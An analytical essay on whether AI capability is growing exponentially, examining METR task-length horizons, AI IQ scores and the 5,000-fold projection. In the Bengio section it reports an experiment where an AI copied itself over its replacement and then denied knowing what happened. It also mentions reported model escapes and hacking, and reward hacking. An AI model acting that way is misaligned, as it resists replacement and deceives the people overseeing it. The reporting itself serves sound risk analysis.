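# Is AI Capability Growing Exponentially, and Does That Make Loss of Control a Leading Present Risk?

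## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly. According to a widely repeated argument, AI capability (sometimes called AI "IQ" in popular writing) is growing exponentially and people will soon be unable to control what they have built, so losing control of AI is among the most serious present risks. Versions of this argument have reached the United States Senate and the California legislature. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban AI surpassing human intelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

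Capability here means what an AI system can do when somebody sets it to a task and it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do unprompted. Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A very capable system could stay under control, and a feeble one could slip out of it, so the argument needs something to connect the two. Spelled out, it has five premises:

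1. Researchers can measure AI capability.
2. The measure has grown exponentially.
3. It will go on growing that way for long enough to matter.
4. More capable AI is harder to control.
5. The means of control will not keep pace.

Therefore loss of control is a leading risk now.

Growth in a measurement, in capability and in danger are easy to confuse. Someone could accept that a score has doubled at regular intervals for years and still doubt that ability doubled with it, or accept that ability doubled and still doubt that danger grew at the same rate.

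In this argument, exponential growth affects how soon AI might become uncontrollable. If a regulator takes three years to write a rule while a measure of AI doubles every seven months, the measure will be about 35 times higher when the rule takes effect than when drafting began. Steady growth could also make AI uncontrollable, but later, so showing that growth isn't exponential would not by itself refute the conclusion.

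### Bengio and Sanders

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, covered nearly every step of the argument in one talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025). He started from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model has a stated chance of completing, usually 50%. The horizon had been doubling every seven months, and Bengio extrapolated the line to "human level in five years". (At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 380 hours in five years, or more than nine working weeks.) He added that the chart covers a particular family of tasks.

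Bengio then turned to experiments. In one, an AI system found information that a new version would replace it, copied itself over that version, and told the person who asked that it did not know what had happened. Bengio sees such results as early signs of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Deliberate large-scale harm requires both the ability and the aim to cause it. He doubts that anyone will halt the growth of AI systems' abilities, so his own research focuses on their aims.

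He concluded by arguing that nobody knows how probable the catastrophic scenarios are, and that precaution should apply when the potential harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown. This conclusion is more careful than "loss of control is a leading risk" because it does not rank the risk against others, though it may be enough to justify the same policies.

Bengio's slides present the reasoning even more briefly. In those for the European Systemic Risk Board, the chart "Exponential progress on agency" comes directly before the statement that we do not know how to align AI. Agency here means the ability to plan and act towards goals. In his slides for the California State Assembly, the same chart comes before evidence of AI systems trying to escape. The claim that control is falling behind also recurs in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*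 (2026) summarises the report's message as capabilities accelerating while mitigation fails to keep up.

Sanders has made two different cases. In one, recorded in the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate on 25 February that AI companies were making their models "smarter and smarter and smarter", cited METR's seven-month doubling as evidence, and warned that human beings could lose control over the planet. He quoted METR correctly, as a finding about the length of tasks, but the inference that the models were getting smarter was his own.

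By August the argument no longer included the trend. Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that control was already failing. He said that an OpenAI model had hacked into another company's computers and that Anthropic and Meta had reported escapes of their own. He also quoted a warning from scientists at the companies that capability might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Apart from that warning, his case rests on the incidents, and whatever they show about control would hold even if capability were not growing.

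METR's chart nevertheless helped set off this campaign for a slowdown, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which names Bengio and Sanders among the advocates. News reports have spread METR's finding more widely but described it less carefully. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported it as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, which turns a finding about the length of software tasks into a claim about AI in general.

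### Exponential growth and its look-alike

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. If it starts at A and takes time T to double (its doubling time), it reaches A × 2^(t/T) after time t. The table compares exponential growth that doubles every seven months with two other patterns.

| Months | Adds 1 each period | Doubles each period | Base-2 logarithm of the doubling column | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 |
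|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| 21 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 28 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 13.9 |
| 35 | 6 | 32 | 5 | 24.4 |
| 42 | 7 | 64 | 6 | 39.3 |
| 49 | 8 | 128 | 7 | 56.4 |
| 56 | 9 | 256 | 8 | 72.1 |

"Exponential" describes the shape of a growth curve, and exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially but take 35 years to double. The shape is alarming because each number in a doubling sequence, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so people who judge by the past keep finding that most of the growth has only just happened.

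On an ordinary plot, the early part of such a series looks almost flat. A logarithmic plot spaces its vertical axis by multiplication, so the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 8 to 16. The doublings then become equal steps, as in the logarithm column, and exponential growth appears as a straight line whose steepness gives the doubling time. This is why Bengio could call a straight line exponential. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) places METR's chart in the tradition of Moore's law, the observation that the density of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals.

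The last column follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. It rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and levels off. For the first two or three periods it is almost indistinguishable from doubling. At 28 months it is slightly behind, at 14 against 16, and at 56 months it has reached 72 against 256. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this early similarity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data, because with data from only the early part of the curve, small differences produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. METR also reports no sign of the growth slowing.

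People disagree about which mistake is more likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) describes a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's trend was an S-curve near its plateau. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. The post calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". The episode is evidence against that forecast, but it gives little evidence about whether a plateau will come later, because a logistic curve stays close to an exponential until it bends.

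### The 5,000-fold projection

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) turn a growth rate into a claim about capability. They project that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, its 2025 model. Their larger thesis is that AI that companies develop in pursuit of endless growth will be more dangerous than AI from an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone.

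Their supplement shows how they calculated the number. Of the 32 models in METR's data, they used the ten with "gpt" in their names, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They divided each model's METR time horizon at 80% success by GPT-4's and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the results. The doubling time, ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the slope of that line, came to about seven months. They extended the line to 2030 to get the projection.

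The arithmetic is correct. Twelve doublings give a 4,096-fold increase, so a 5,000-fold increase takes about 12.3. At seven months each, that is 86 months, which runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2030.

The 5,000-fold growth, though, is in the length of the tasks a model can complete. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a time horizon of four minutes at 50% success. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives about 333 hours, or a little over eight 40-hour weeks. (At 80% success both lengths would be shorter.) The projection is therefore that a model in 2030 will have an even chance of completing a software task that takes an expert two months, while GPT-4 had an even chance at one that takes four minutes. That may well prove right, and it would matter a great deal if it did, but the data don't show that such a model would be "5,000 times more capable".

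The multiple is also very sensitive to the growth rate. For all 32 models together, O'Neill and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 6.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Over 86 months, the multiple would be about 20,600 with the shortest doubling time in that interval and about 2,100 with the longest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. These figures are for 50% success, but METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. At the rate since 2023, the multiple would reach 5,000 in under four and a half years and about a million in 86 months. O'Neill and colleagues add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

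### What "times more capable" requires

One thing can be 5,000 times more capable than another only if capability has a ratio scale, which is a scale with a true zero, like length. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like first, second and third place in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal differences, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68, which is not a doubling. Kelvins do have a true zero, and there the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, so the warmer is 3.5% hotter.

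Claiming that one model is more capable than another requires only an ordinal scale, while claiming that progress is speeding up requires an interval scale. "Growing exponentially" and "5,000 times" both require a ratio scale because they describe multiplication by some factor. Task length is measured on a ratio scale, so eight minutes is twice as long as four, but the ability to do an eight-minute task is not necessarily twice the ability to do a four-minute one.

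Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have the same problem. A model that gets 40 questions out of 100 right scores twice as high as one that gets 20, but whether it has twice the ability depends on which questions it got right and how hard the next 20 will be.

The article by O'Neill and colleagues, for example, describes AI in 2030 as 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. Those figures imply that GPT-5 is 25 times more capable than GPT-4. The article also cites a framework that scores AI across ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%, a little over double. GPT-5 is ahead on both measures, but the size of its lead differs by a factor of about twelve. The framework could not show a 5,000-fold gain over GPT-4 in any case, because a perfect score is less than four times GPT-4's 27%.

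### The Keeling curve

In climate science, a rising line on a chart did become a sound basis for policy. The Keeling curve records carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The concentration rose from about 316 parts per million in 1959 to a record monthly average of 432 in May 2026, according to *CO2 is piling up faster every decade* (2026), and the curve has been getting steeper. In *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt argues that AI needs measurements that can guide policy in the same way, and he cites METR's time horizons as a compelling example.

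One chart plots a concentration in parts per million, a ratio scale, and instruments measure that concentration in the air. METR's chart plots a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement of a physical quantity, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so a better statistical model can change the values. They do not dispute that the estimates have grown exponentially.

A larger difference is that nobody has a formula that turns a time horizon into a chance of losing control, whereas physics ties carbon dioxide to warming. That physics is why the Keeling curve worries people, although carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa has not doubled since 1959. A page of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group traces the quantitative account to Svante Arrhenius in 1896. Arrhenius also found that warming follows roughly the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds about the same number of degrees, and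 exponential growth in carbon dioxide would raise the temperature steadily. Without a comparable formula for AI, nobody can say whether each doubling of the time horizon adds a fixed amount of danger, multiplies it, or adds nothing until some threshold.

Steinhardt concedes much of this. He writes that the causal chain from emissions to warming was scientifically clear, which made carbon dioxide the natural thing to measure, but that what to measure for AI is "less obvious". He makes a modest claim for the chart, which is that AI agents that can finish week-long tasks without supervision pose different problems from agents limited to minutes of work, and that if the trend continues, month-long tasks could be within reach in a few years. That is a good reason to keep measuring. But while physics connects the Keeling curve to warming, finding out whether more capable AI is harder to control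 requires evidence beyond the chart.

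## Whether an AI can have an IQ that grows exponentially

Popular versions of the argument often express AI capability as an IQ, which most readers are familiar with. For example, Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reported that the top AI score on one IQ test had risen from 135 to 145 in a year, and called this "exponential growth". Two scores aren't enough to tell exponential growth from linear growth. If the score kept growing by 7% a year, it would double in a little under ten years to 270, which isn't a meaningful IQ.

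### How psychologists make an IQ score

An IQ expresses a person's rank among other people as a position on a bell curve. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people and count each person's right answers. They work out what share of the sample each total beats, then find the point on the bell curve with the same share of people below it. The curve has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Jaš (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, gives the conversion as

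IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the share of people who score lower and Φ⁻¹ turns that share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Someone who beats 97.7% of people is two standard deviations above the mean and has an IQ of 130. The same curve gives the rarity of each score.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
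| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

About one living person would have an IQ of 195 or more, and there is no population from which to define scores beyond that. Actual tests reach their limit at much lower scores. A sample of 2,000 people would contain two or three with IQs above 145, far too few to distinguish 160 from 175.

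An IQ of 10,000 is undefined because IQ ranks a person against other people, and there are far too few people for such a rank to exist. The formula still places the score at 660 standard deviations above the mean, but only one person would reach it in a population whose size is a number more than 94,000 digits long.

Doubling an IQ score has no meaning even within the human range, because IQ has no true zero. Psychologists chose a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 for convenience. Had they chosen 500 and 100, two people with IQs of 70 and 140 would have scored 300 and 767 with the same answers, and the second score would be about 2.6 times the first instead of double.

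An AI's IQ score could become exponentially rarer without its ability growing exponentially, because rarity doesn't measure ability. A one-in-a-million runner, for example, is not a thousand times as fast as a one-in-a-thousand runner. A score of 145 is 17 times as rare as 130, and 160 is 43 times as rare as 145. The multiplier keeps rising, so even an IQ that rose in a straight line would become rare faster than exponentially.

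### What AI models score

Many of the AI IQ scores in the news come from Tracking AI, a website run by Maxim Lott. He gives each model the Mensa Norway test, a set of 35 pattern puzzles that anyone can take online, and a second set of questions that he keeps off the internet. For models that can't see images, he describes the puzzles in words.

Lott wrote the second set after OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, got 25 of the 35 Mensa Norway questions right. He wanted to know whether o1 had seen the answers in its training data. o1 kept its lead over other models on the new questions, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*.

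Scores on both sets have risen since. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 150 on the public test, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. Voronoi's *The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) put the vision version of that model at 145, the same score as xAI's Grok-4.20.

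In July 2026, several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished questions, becoming the first models to pass 130. Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and the next models scored about 117 to 123. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reports these scores and cautions that such tests mainly reflect abstract reasoning and leave out factual accuracy, tool use and long-term planning.

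These results allow a check on an earlier forecast. Jaš took the best monthly scores from May 2024 to September 2025, fitted straight lines and extended them. On the public test, the line reached 160 in May 2026 and 170 in September. On the unpublished test, it reached 140 in June 2026. The actual scores, 150 in the spring and 136 in July, fell short of the straight lines, and exponential growth would have put them higher still. (Jaš's paper is a weak source in other respects, and its reference list includes what looks like a placeholder identifier, but anyone can compare its forecast with the later scores.)

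The shortfall may be due more to the tests than to the models. o1 answered 25 of 35 questions correctly, so later models could improve on its score by at most ten. A short test like this could not show exponential growth even if it were happening.

AI IQ, a site by the engineer Ryan Shea, avoids the 35-question ceiling because it doesn't use an IQ test. As VentureBeat explained in May 2026, Shea takes results from 12 benchmarks in abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, and converts each to an IQ using a curve he sets by hand. He then averages the scores for the four areas. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 75 in October 2023 and the best models scored about 135 in early 2026, a gain of roughly two points a month.

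This apparently steady growth depends on how Shea drew his curves. No sample of the general population has taken all 12 benchmarks, so the scores aren't ranks among people, and another engineer could draw different curves from the same results and get growth that speeds up or slows down. Critics also complained that Shea had not published the data and exact formulas behind his curves.

### Whether the scores mean the same for a model as for a person

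Leaked questions are the most obvious worry. o3 scored 20 points higher on the public test than on the unpublished one, a score that about one person in 120 reaches rather than one in 7. GPT-4o, an older model, got 95 and 64. Models learn from text on the internet, where people discuss the Mensa Norway puzzles, so memorization probably explains part of the gap. But the unpublished questions may also be harder. Outsiders can't check, because the questions are kept secret so that they stay out of training data. Leaks are a poor explanation for the rise in scores on the unpublished test, from o3's 116 to GPT-5.6's 136.

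A second objection is that human norms may not apply to models. We can reasonably expect a person who scores 150 on pattern puzzles to learn new games quickly, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that a common factor, g, explains this pattern. The evidence comes from people, so a model's score supports the same expectation only if these skills are also correlated in models.

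ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the test-taker into small game-like environments without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 all scored under 1% on it in March 2026, while people scored 100%. That same spring, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 on the Mensa Norway IQ test, a score that about one person in 2,300 would reach. A prediction based on that IQ of how the model would handle an unfamiliar game would have been badly wrong.

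GPT-6.2 had overcome that weakness by November 2026, scoring 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Other gaps remain. On 24 November Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models answer simple questions correctly across repeated attempts and slight changes of wording (Levytam, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, 2026). The best models solved nearly every type of task at least once, but none of the 18 models tested got through all the repetitions without a mistake (Techkoll, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test*, 2026). A person with an IQ of 136 makes careless mistakes too, but a test that counts each puzzle once gives little information about reliability, which matters a great deal when a model works unsupervised.

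A model's score also depends on the software around it. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's own system. In a study that PsyPost describes, researchers gave a reasoning test to a chatbot in three modes and got three different results. The scores changed again when they had one AI draft an answer, a second criticise it and a third suggest a revision. Test conditions affect human scores too, so psychologists standardise them before collecting norms, but nobody has settled which set-up should be standard for an AI.

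### The case for a general factor in AI

A single number for AI capability still has some basis, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do across mental tests. As a small example, between 7 October and 20 November 2026 ARC Prize listed 13 entries with scores on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Ranking the entries by either set gives almost the same order. The only exception is Mercury 3 Preview, which scored slightly higher on the second set than two models that beat it on the first.

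These are similar puzzles from one organisation, so some agreement is unsurprising. Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to results from a much wider range of benchmarks. It doesn't call the score an IQ, and it warns that the absolute values are meaningless by themselves, although comparisons between models are valid.

But the correlation may have a different cause in models. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Newer AI models tend to be trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which would raise many scores together even if the underlying skills were largely unrelated. Developers also work to improve results on the same well-known benchmarks. A general factor could still be useful for ranking models, but it need not be the same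 as g.

Even when tests rank models in the same order, they can disagree about how far apart the models are. Gemini 4 Argon and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are two points apart on ARC-AGI-1, at 98.5% and 96.5%, and about ten points apart on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3 they score 97.46% and 2.55%. Differences in set-up may account for some of that last gap, but ARC Prize saw a similar jump when it studied how GPT-6 Astra played. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a frontier model that has worked out a game's rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If abilities can arrive this suddenly, a model with a small lead on one test may have an enormous lead on another, and a steadily rising average may not show when a new ability appears.

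### Arguments that give superintelligence an IQ

Writers on AI risk have used IQs far above the human range. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt suggested that a superintelligence could have an IQ of a million or more, but added that a human test scale would mean nothing to it. Such a score would mean nothing to people either, because IQ ranks people against each other and no one would rank that high.

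Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, reportedly used IQ to illustrate recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. In his example, an AI with an IQ of 150 upgrades itself to 170 and then to 250, "very soon leaving humans way behind". The quotation comes from gentic.news' *Stuart Russell Warns of Rapid AI Self-Improvement*, which took it from a post on X and names no lecture or interview. The primary source is unknown, but it may be a December 2025 podcast interview whose Zeno.FM listing includes a chapter titled "The Fast Takeoff Is Coming".

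About one person in 650,000 has an IQ of 170. An IQ of 250 is ten standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to one person in 10²³, and 10²³ is roughly a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. So the second upgrade in the example, unlike the first, falls outside the range of human ranks. The remark still works as an illustration because its reasoning doesn't depend on the numbers. An AI that is better than its designers at AI research could design a better successor, which could then do the same. The speed of this process would depend on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which IQ scores don't measure.

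El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, rely more heavily on IQ. They argue that companies are racing towards AI that will far exceed human intelligence and might displace humanity through indifference. The abstract of their second version referred to machines' "hypothetical IQs". The third version changed this to "estimated cognitive capacities", which sounds more like a measurement, although the paper contains no estimates from tests of AI. "IQ" is still a keyword, and the conclusion still depends on it, claiming that humans "remain competitors" when AI has an IQ of 200 but "become invisible" when it reaches 1000.

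El Louadi and Ben Romdhane equate an IQ of 1000 with a million times human problem-solving capacity, which they say would leave humans with 0.0001% of the total. This conversion does not follow from the definition of IQ, and they offer no evidence for it or any other. If each IQ point multiplied capacity by the same factor, a millionfold gain between IQs of 100 and 1000 would mean that capacity doubled about every 45 points, so someone with an IQ of 145 would have about twice the capacity of an average person.

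The 0.0001% figure is also ambiguous. It is correct if the AI has a million times the capacity of all humanity. If the AI has a million times the capacity of one person, and capacities add up, eight billion people together have 8,000 times as much as the AI.

They concede that IQ is a human measure that misses other forms of intelligence, and that the intelligence explosion is a theory without empirical confirmation. They also cite the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that people fail to understand exponential growth. That failure would explain why people underestimate AI capability if it is growing exponentially, but it is not evidence that the growth is exponential. They include a table of expert predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, which range from 2026 to after 2050.

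Most of their argument doesn't depend on IQ. They define superintelligence as AI whose abilities far exceed those of the best human brains in virtually all domains. Researchers can check that one domain at a time, even where no human can write the questions. A forum post, *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, describes a proposal to have the AI write a test that human experts can't answer, even with their usual tools, but whose answers they can verify and understand once they see them. An AI that wrote such a test would be ahead of people in that field, although the test wouldn't show by how much. The argument also includes the claims that competition makes companies reluctant to stop, that nobody has solved alignment, and that a powerful system could do great harm through indifference, none of which requires a numerical score.

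El Louadi and Ben Romdhane write that "everything depends on when the AI becomes incomparably smarter than us", and the step from an IQ of 200 to 1000 was their only way of marking that point. Without it, they can still argue that more capable AI would be more dangerous, but they cannot work out how close the danger is.

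## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can do

METR measures time horizons in minutes or hours. This scale has no upper limit because somebody can always write a longer task, whereas IQ scores stop where there are no more people to rank. METR's chart of these horizons is the strongest evidence that anything about AI capability is growing exponentially.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. Kwa and colleagues adapted item-response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists use to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. They estimated ability from the results but measured each task's difficulty separately, by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian call this the key idea of the chart.

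### Choosing the tasks and timing people

The original suite had 170 tasks. Most of them (97) came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight hours each. The remaining 66 were new tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023. These examples give an idea of the range:

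| Time a person needs | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for graphics processors |

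A program scores every task. Some tasks are graded on a scale rather than as right or wrong, and for those the researchers set a pass mark at about human level. On RE-Bench, for example, a model passes if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

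People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so nearly half of the attempts had no effect on the recorded task lengths. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks and estimated those lengths themselves. The share of tasks with estimated lengths has since grown. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the lengths in the 228-task suite METR adopted in 2026 are expert estimates.

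The people also started each task without prior context, and with the same instructions as the models. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

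### From passes and failures to a horizon

A model attempts each task inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task, and METR now does six runs. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking and rescore them where necessary. Reward hacking is when a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended.

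Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a curve to this decline:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task and the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

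METR's software chooses the h and β that best fit the model's record of passes and failures. Variants of the same task each count for less than an unrelated task, so a family of nine similar tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones. The fitted logistic curve describes how one model's success falls with task length. It has no bearing on whether progress over the years will also follow a logistic curve and level off.

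Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6. Two hours is 30 minutes doubled twice, so the model's predicted success on a 30-minute task is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Task length | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 shorter | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 shorter | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 shorter | 65% |
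| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 longer | 35% |
| 8 hours | 2 longer | 23% |
| 16 hours | 3 longer | 14% |

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% horizon. σ(x) is 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and 1.39/0.6 is about 2.3 doublings. Two hours halved 2.3 times is about 24 minutes. So even by this fairly weak standard of dependability, a model with a "two-hour horizon" is dependable only on tasks a fifth as long. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

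The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% success (204 days) as at 50% (207 days). This match adds less support than two independent measurements would, because both horizons are calculated from the same two numbers, h and β. METR (2026) explained in January that a model's 80% horizon can even fall when the model gets better at hard tasks. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short ones.

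Nguyen and Fithian tested a simpler version, first tried in a METR research note, in which all models share one β. It predicted held-out results better than METR's own version did on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two horizons must grow at the same rate.

In the last step, METR plots each frontier model's horizon h against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, log h = a + b × date. If the logarithms are base 2, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time in days. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the estimation doesn't force the points onto a line.

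### What a horizon does not measure

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends working. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up, so a model can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

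The 50% reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistency on the same task, so it doesn't mean that a model always succeeds at half of the tasks of that length, or that it has an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

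METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. An eight-hour horizon therefore would not mean that AI could do every job with an eight-hour day, or any particular share of jobs. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work.

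### Results from 2019 to early 2026

In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found horizons ranging from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A rough calculation from the two end points gives a similar result. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which is one doubling every 6.3 months. This is a little faster than the fitted trend because o3 lies above the line, which Kwa and colleagues took as a sign that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

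Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by randomly resampling the real task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the trend each time. Individual models' horizons varied a lot between samples, but they tended to rise and fall together. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon goes up and the slope of the trend line hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

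METR's researchers also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1, a 2024 model, did this in only 2 of 32, although its failures were on harder tasks. It gave up too early more often, in 16 cases compared with GPT-4's 8. The drop in repeated actions suggests that some of the growth in horizons comes from models getting better at recovering from mistakes, which matters more in longer tasks.

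In January 2026 METR replaced the suite. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. The table gives doubling times on both suites, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
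|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
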